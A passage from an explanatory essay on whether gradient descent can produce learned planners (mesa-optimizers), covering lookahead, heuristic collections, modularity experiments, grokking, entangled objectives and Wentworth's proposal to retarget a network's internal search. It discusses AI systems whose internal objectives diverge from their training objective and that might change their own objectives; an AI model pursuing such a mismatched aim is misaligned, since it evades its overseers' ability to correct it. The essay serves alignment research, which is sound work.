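| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |

The losses in the table are divided by p. On this scale, a model that always outputs zero scores 1.26. With p = 0.01, there is about a 90% chance that the model never needs a particular sine, but it learned to compute the sines anyway. Gradient descent can therefore build a feature that doesn't help the current output, because the loss also includes later outputs. "What lowers the loss now" in the fourth premise has to mean the whole training loss, not only the error on the current step.

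On ordinary text, Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in small models like GPT-2, which suggests that most of their information about later words consists of breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in a model with 2.8 billion weights.

Breadcrumbs are a plausible first stage of lookahead. A feature that helps predict the next word lowers the loss immediately and incidentally gives the model some information about later words. Further training could strengthen that information because it is useful later, and the model could start to use it when choosing earlier words. None of the studies here traced a feature through all these stages. Neither pre-caching nor breadcrumbs is planning by itself, since a model can store useful information without using it to evaluate its options.

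### Planners and collections of heuristics

Some abilities that seem to need a general algorithm come from many narrow rules instead. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that neural networks can do arithmetic by combining many heuristics. For 83 + 94, for example, one rule might favour answers that end in 7 and another might favour answers between 170 and 180. Together they pick out 177, although neither rule adds the numbers.

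Lookahead in chess could work similarly, with separate rules for many common sacrifices and checkmates. Cruz acknowledges that his results can't show whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. Training can add heuristics one at a time, each lowering the loss, so if the chess network is only a collection of heuristics, it is not a counterexample to the irreducibility argument's claim that planners cannot develop gradually.

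A blended planner and a collection of heuristics both lack a separate world model, so its absence can't distinguish them. They differ in how widely the network reuses the same operations. A blended planner applies a few operations repeatedly, as the tree-searching transformer does when it climbs from node to node, while a collection of heuristics uses different rules for different situations. Disabling one operation in a planner should therefore cause failures in many otherwise unrelated situations, while disabling one heuristic should affect only the situations it covers.

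On new problems, a planner with limited depth should do worse as the goal gets further away, even when each step is familiar, while heuristics should fail mainly when the situation looks unfamiliar, even if the goal is close. The tree-searching transformer fits the first pattern, because it needs its extra mechanisms once the goal is more than five levels away. The chess network fits neither pattern well, because it uses one head for the third, fifth and seventh moves but different heads for different kinds of position.

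A more direct test is to edit a predicted consequence and check whether the choice changes as it should. Lin and colleagues did this by making the network treat h7 as defended. Repeating the test in many positions, with combinations of pieces rare or absent in training, would make it much harder to explain the results by memorised patterns. Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules, but the network has no input that describes the rules, so even a network that plans would fail if nothing in the position revealed the change.

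## Whether entangled planners become modular, and what they pursue

The networks described so far plan within one game or one type of graph. A defender of the irreducibility argument could accept that some of them blend prediction with evaluation, and reply that blending works only because these networks do so little. A planner that could pursue any objective would need separate parts, so training would meet the same barrier at a later stage. The reply has four premises and a conclusion:

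1. A blended planner works only for objectives like those it trained on.
2. A general planner has to accept new objectives without further training.
3. To do this, it needs a separate world model, evaluator and selection mechanism.
4. Separating these parts brings no benefit until the separation is complete.
5. Therefore, gradient descent cannot turn a blended planner into a general one.

### What a general planner needs

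The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. This definition describes only what the process does, so it doesn't imply that the process needs three components.

The map of numbers and the tree-searching transformer both fit the definition for a fairly broad range of goals, because each takes its goal as part of its input. A planner this general has to keep its *objective* separate from the rest of its computation, but it can still blend prediction with scoring, as these two do.

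The reply is right that blending limits a planner. The map of numbers can't use a new discount unless every connection changes. It also can't represent "collect both rewards, in either order", because the best move depends on which reward the traveller already has, and each square holds only one number. Every blended design excludes some objectives, but different designs exclude different ones, so generality is a matter of degree. A network could become more general by accepting a few more objectives at a time.

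Wentworth's account of how people search also makes gradual generality more plausible. He thinks people rarely generate complete plans and then discard the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store first looks for a free hour, since free hours are scarcer than stores, and then picks a store near where they will be. A general way to find such shortcuts is to ignore most of a problem's constraints at first. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the goal, which is a useful guide for many starting points and goals. Wentworth concludes that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not on the goal. If so, much of what a planner learns while pursuing one objective will help it pursue others.

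One commenter, Oliver Sourbut, objected that the definition is too broad because it seems to include formulas that calculate the best answer without weighing any proposals. A network could therefore be general in Wentworth's sense and still not plan.

### Why training might favour general search

Suppose a network has to reach any of 50 goals on a map of 100 squares, with four moves from each square. If it stores a score for every combination of square, move and goal, it needs 100 × 4 × 50 = 20,000 numbers. A network like the map of numbers needs only 400 connections, one for each move from each square, because it reuses them for every goal. It also learns more from each trip, because a wall it finds on the way to one goal changes its routes to the other 49.

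Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour compact solutions like this. They think even a single maze might be enough if it is long and training strongly favours short programs, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn. Wentworth gives a reason why gradient descent might favour compact solutions. If a solution needs few weights, the other weights can take almost any value, so more of the possible networks implement it and training is more likely to find one.

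He also argues that general search is useful even to a network with a single final goal. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to solve smaller problems first, such as how to reach Sacramento. In Sokoban, the player has to walk to a new square before many pushes, so a routine that can find a route to any square is useful even though the goal of the game never changes. This counts against the fourth premise of the reply, because a routine that accepts only some destinations already helps with some subproblems, and each destination added makes it useful for more.

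Thane Ruthenis proposed another pressure in the comments on Wentworth's essay. If failure in an unfamiliar situation is fatal, only agents that can work out a new response survive.

### The cost of searching

The 20,000 stored scores have one clear advantage, which is speed. The network chooses a move by comparing four numbers. The map of numbers may have to update all 400 connections ten times, a total of 4,000 operations, before information from a goal ten steps away reaches the traveller.

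Ivan Vendrov argued that computational demands like this undermine the case for learned search. The shortest program for a task is often extremely slow. For example, one very short program sorts cards by shuffling them at random until they are in order, which takes an average of about 3.6 million shuffles for ten cards. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is valuable. Gradient descent adjusts a network whose size and running time are already fixed, so there is no benefit in saving space by using more computation. Any computation the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for better heuristics. Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes, where search may need little more computation than the alternatives.

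Hubinger and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They expected that penalizing a program's length would favour mesa-optimizers and that penalizing its running time would disfavour them. They also noted that evolution specifies a brain indirectly, through DNA, which puts pressure on the brain's design to be compact. Gradient descent lacks this pressure because it sets every weight directly.

Wentworth replied that the objection applies to crude search, which lists possible actions and checks each one, but not to search guided by good heuristics. Vendrov conceded that general methods for producing heuristics were a strong reason to expect something like efficient search inside trained networks. He also accepted the argument from subproblems, but only for recurrent networks, which can run the same weights repeatedly. Of the two planners described in most detail above, the Sokoban network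 is recurrent and the tree-searching transformer is not.

Vendrov still rejected the claim that training prefers compact programs. He thought the usual penalty on squared weights favours small weights, not short descriptions. He argued that if large networks contained compact solutions, engineers should be able to compress a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq answered that a solution leaving half the directions in weight space free is already very compact, and that engineers may not be able to turn those free directions into weights they can delete. He had unfinished mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be roughly equivalent, and Vendrov agreed that such an equivalence would matter a great deal to their disagreement.

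Neither of them showed which pressure is stronger in practice. But they disagreed about what training favours, while the relocated barrier is a claim about what training can reach. Hubinger and colleagues came closer to that claim when they suggested that training might need "a significant portion of the algorithm" in place before performance improved. They said this would depend on how well training escapes dead ends.

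### Experiments in which modules appeared

Biologists have studied a similar problem. Organisms are highly modular, but typical computer simulations of evolution produce designs that are not, which the forum post *Evolution of Modularity* calls "a mess". Kashtan and Alon, in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, suggested that the difference comes from the goals. They evolved networks while repeatedly switching between goals that shared the same subproblems. For example, a network might first have to detect whether an image has objects on both sides, and then whether it has an object on at least one side. Both tasks require the network to examine each side, and only the way it combines the two results changes.

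Under these conditions, modular networks evolved. Kashtan and Alon's explanation is that changing the goal led the population to a region where good solutions to each goal lie close together, so a few mutations were enough to switch between them. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later derived the effect in a simple mathematical model and explained why changing goals can make evolution much faster than a constant goal.

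Changing goals don't always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations in which the target for a gene network kept alternating. Modularity did not increase for any combination of settings, whether the whole target alternated or only half of it.

In 2013, Clune and colleagues found a different way to evolve modular networks, described in the review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*. They evolved networks to recognise objects on the left and right of an eight-pixel retina. Selection for performance alone produced non-modular networks that adapted slowly to new environments. When the researchers added a mild pressure to use fewer connections, modular networks evolved. Bushnaq reported that penalising connections also seemed to help in his group's experiments, and guessed that a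 penalty on squared weights would have the same effect, but he had not seen anyone test it.

These experiments support the claim that modularity can emerge without a designer, but the modules divided up the task, for instance into left and right parts. None tested whether a planner would separate its world model from its evaluator. Most also used evolution, which can sometimes get past regions of the search space where gradient descent would stop.

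### Separating in small steps

A small calculation can show when blended functions would separate under gradient descent. Suppose one part of a planner has to report x, which is −1 if a reward is nearer than average and 1 if it is further. The part also receives y, which is −1 for a small reward and 1 for a large one. It outputs ax + by, and the correct output is x. With a = 1 and b = 0, it predicts distance and ignores the reward's size. With a = b = ½, it mixes the two.

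At first, large rewards are always far away, so x and y are equal and any weights that add up to 1 give a perfect output. A penalty on squared weights then favours an equal mixture, since the squares add up to 0.5 for weights of ½ and ½, but to 1 for weights of 1 and 0. The penalty therefore produces entanglement in this example, contrary to Bushnaq's guess.

Now suppose the rewards change so that every size occurs equally often at every distance. If we ignore the penalty, the average loss becomes ½[(1 − a)² + b²].

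| Weights | Average loss after the rewards change |
|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 (mixed) | 0.25 |
| a = 0.55, b = 0.45 | 0.20 |
| a = 0.75, b = 0.25 | 0.06 |
| a = 1, b = 0 (separate) | 0 |
| a = 0, b = 1 (only the reward's size) | 1 |

Every step from the mixture to the separate predictor lowers the loss, so the fourth premise of the reply is false here. The last row shows a risk of penalizing the number of connections. While x and y are equal, the penalty favours the correct separation no more than it favours b = 1 and a = 0, a predictor that ignores distance. That predictor uses only one connection, but it does worse than the mixture once the rewards change. A preference for few connections therefore pushes the network towards some simple structure, but not necessarily towards the correct separation, as varied objectives do.

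This example is easy because the network can gradually turn one solution into the other. If it had to build a new mechanism from several parts that only work together, the existing planner could slow the process down. In the three-factor model described earlier, the product abc took about 99 units of time to reach half of its target of 1. Suppose a blended planner already supplies 95% of the correct output, leaving the product to supply the remaining 0.05. The error that drives learning is then 20 times smaller from the start, and the product takes about 1,950 units to reach half of its new target. So a late barrier is possible, and a better blended planner would make it worse. Similarly, the two-layer transformer's memory strategy kept it from learning to match characters.

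### Grokking

Networks sometimes replace one working solution with another during training. The best-known case is *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. It typically happens in small networks that learn arithmetic from a limited set of sums. Vendrov cites an analysis by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda as an example of a weight penalty slowly selecting a general algorithm over memorisation.

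A rough calculation shows how a penalty can do this. Suppose memorising 100 examples takes 100 weights and a general method takes 10. Let m be the share of each answer supplied by memory and g the share supplied by the general method, with m + g = 1, and let each weight be as large as the share it supplies. The outputs are correct for every m and g, but the penalty is proportional to 100m² + 10g². That sum is 100 for pure memory, 81.1 when the general method supplies a tenth of the answer, 27.5 when it supplies half, and 9.1 when it supplies nine tenths. The network can therefore shift gradually from memory to the general method without ever losing accuracy on its training examples.

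This is a useful precedent for a blended planner becoming modular, because it shows that a network can change its method without first getting worse. But the penalty has to favour the new method, and in the distance example it favoured the blend. The general method must also already exist in a weak form. If it depends on a product of several small weights, the penalty may shrink them to zero, as it did in the three-factor model.

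Grokking also depends on repeating a limited set of training examples, so that memorisation can succeed. Ruthenis pointed out that developers of current models generally don't repeat training examples. Without repetition, a network that fails on new examples has a higher loss straight away, so the pressure to generalise is more direct. But a blended planner that handles every objective in its training doesn't fail on new examples of the same kind, so the loss wouldn't favour a planner that could also handle other objectives.

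The reply therefore does not prove that general planners are unreachable. A late barrier could still exist if training covers few objectives, subproblems give the network little reason to reuse its search, and the general mechanism needs several new parts that work only together.

### Without two clean parts

If a planner never separates its parts, it may be unclear what it is trying to achieve. Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who defended heuristics in the discussion of the hash game, went on to raise this problem. He found it plausible that training would produce systems that had broad capabilities and could use them in unfamiliar domains, but did not consist of "two clean parts", an objective and a set of capabilities. In an unfamiliar situation, such a system would have no single obvious mesa-objective. He did not know what would happen then, but thought this problem undercut Hubinger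 and colleagues' account.

Here is how a capable traveller could lack a single objective. Suppose it compares two rewards by size if their distances differ by three steps or less, and otherwise goes to the nearer one. It can choose among three rewards:

- A: a reward of 1 on the second step
- B: a reward of 2 on the fifth step
- C: a reward of 3 on the eighth step

The traveller prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the distances differ by three steps and the further reward is larger. But it prefers A to C, because those distances differ by six steps. No scoring of the three rewards can reproduce these choices, since C would have to score higher than B, B higher than A, and A higher than C. With the usual discount of 0.9, the first two choices are correct and the third is wrong. If training never included rewards more than three steps apart, the loss never penalised the third choice.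 The traveller may still be excellent at finding its way to whichever reward it picks.

Wei Dai, another participant, asked Shah for an example of such a system and whether it would be much more efficient than one with two cleanly separated parts. If not, Dai suggested, developers could use transparency tools and verification to force a clean separation if that turned out to be safer. Shah gave people as an example, because they are often unsure what they want and seem to change their objectives. Someone might plan to have a family and then decide that a life of public service would be more fulfilling. Shah suspected, but wasn't sure, that the messy design would be more efficient, mostly because humans and animals seem to have it. He also thought that engineers might well build something easier to interpret than evolution did.

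Dai thought it was dangerous to let an AI change its objective by itself, unless there was reason to expect it to arrive at good values. He asked how anyone would know that an AI that seemed to follow norms or avoid extreme actions wouldn't later change its mind about that too. Shah answered that he was only predicting what such systems would look like, not claiming that they would be safe. He said they might be more dangerous because their objectives change, or safer because people could persuade them to adopt goals closer to ours.

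In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge the assumption that Shah questioned. They assume that search gives a system enough structure for a coherent objective, but write that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

### Retargeting the search

The structure of a planner also determines whether anyone can correct its objective. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes finding the search process inside a trained AI and pointing it at a better objective. The network must contain a general-purpose search process that accepts different goals and an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends. Researchers would identify both and connect them. If this worked, it would remove the gap between the training objective and the mesa-objective, although someone would still have to choose the right target.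 Wentworth did not consider the plan robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

He also expected that researchers would have to repeat the edit during training, even while the search was only partly formed, to keep a misaligned AI from developing first. A planner that began entangled and became modular later would be hardest to edit at that stage.

Shah doubted that the systems we care about would contain this kind of search. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he pointed out that a model with 10¹⁵ operations available cannot consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but then most of the selection happens when the model generates the plans, and changing the objective used in the final comparison might not help. If a network trained to collect coal generates ten plans for finding coal,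 a new evaluator that scores plans on finding water can only pick the one that happens to pass nearest to a river.

Wentworth answered that good search generates its heuristics by general methods, which would work for the new goal too. The two had been imagining different systems. Shah was thinking of an AI that consists entirely of one search for one objective, and he asked why gradient descent wouldn't fill it with heuristics specific to that objective. Wentworth meant an AI that repeatedly uses a search routine for different subproblems. He would change only the outermost use of the routine and let it set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained network could have this design and saw no strong reason retargeting would fail on it. But he still expected real systems to be tuned to the domains they trained on, with search in a smaller role.

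Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish to argue that a program can have an easily replaceable objective and still plan badly for a new one. Anyone could set Stockfish's search to maximise the number of pawns instead of winning, but its rules for recognising winning moves and its tables of solved endgames would then be useless. If a heuristic narrows 30 possible moves to 3 at each turn, a search six turns deep has to consider 729 lines of play, compared with 729 million without the heuristic. Someone else replied that an AI this specialised would not be generally intelligent, and that general AIs pose most of the risk.

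*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a preliminary study from June 2025, tried to retarget an agent trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a game in which a player gathers resources, crafts tools and fights monsters. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights. Probes predicted its current goal no better from its activations than from the raw description of the game, and adding the probes' patterns to the activations didn't change what the agent pursued.

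Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further on single tasks, such as hunting cows, and moved some of the changed weights into the original. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on that task. So parts of this agent were modular in the sense that a few weights controlled how strongly it pursued a particular goal. But the researcher interpreted the changes as strengthening immediate, goal-specific reactions, and found no general planner that could be given any goal. The method also requires more training for every new goal, so it falls well short of Wentworth's proposal.

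Language models already accept a wide range of goals through their prompts. Shah has since agreed that people can redirect such models easily, but he distinguishes this from finding an explicit objective inside the network and replacing it. He argued that if prompting still worked even on superintelligent systems, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem, and retargeting would be unnecessary. Wentworth's proposal, retargeting the search, was still the final step of his research plan in *The Plan* (2025).

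### Why entanglement is neither safe nor dangerous in itself

An entangled planner can do serious harm with a single competent plan, even if its lack of a single objective makes it seem less likely to pursue one harmful aim with determination. The traveller with circular preferences navigates well in every individual case, and an AI could similarly act on a different tendency in each new situation and carry out each one competently. Some mismatches do seem harmless, such as the step cost missing from the Sokoban network's internal values.

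Entanglement makes objectives harder to find and correct, which would be a loss if Wentworth's proposal otherwise worked. But clean separation also makes it easier to replace a good objective with a bad one. A modular planner with a harmful objective would pursue it consistently in every domain its world model covers, whereas an entangled planner might lose much of its ability outside the situations it trained on.

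The danger depends on what the system does when considerations that agreed during training conflict, and on how capable it remains when they do. Researchers can test this without first finding a separate objective. For the traveller, they would offer it rewards more than three steps apart. For a more capable system, it is difficult to know which considerations always agreed in training, and so which conflicts to test.
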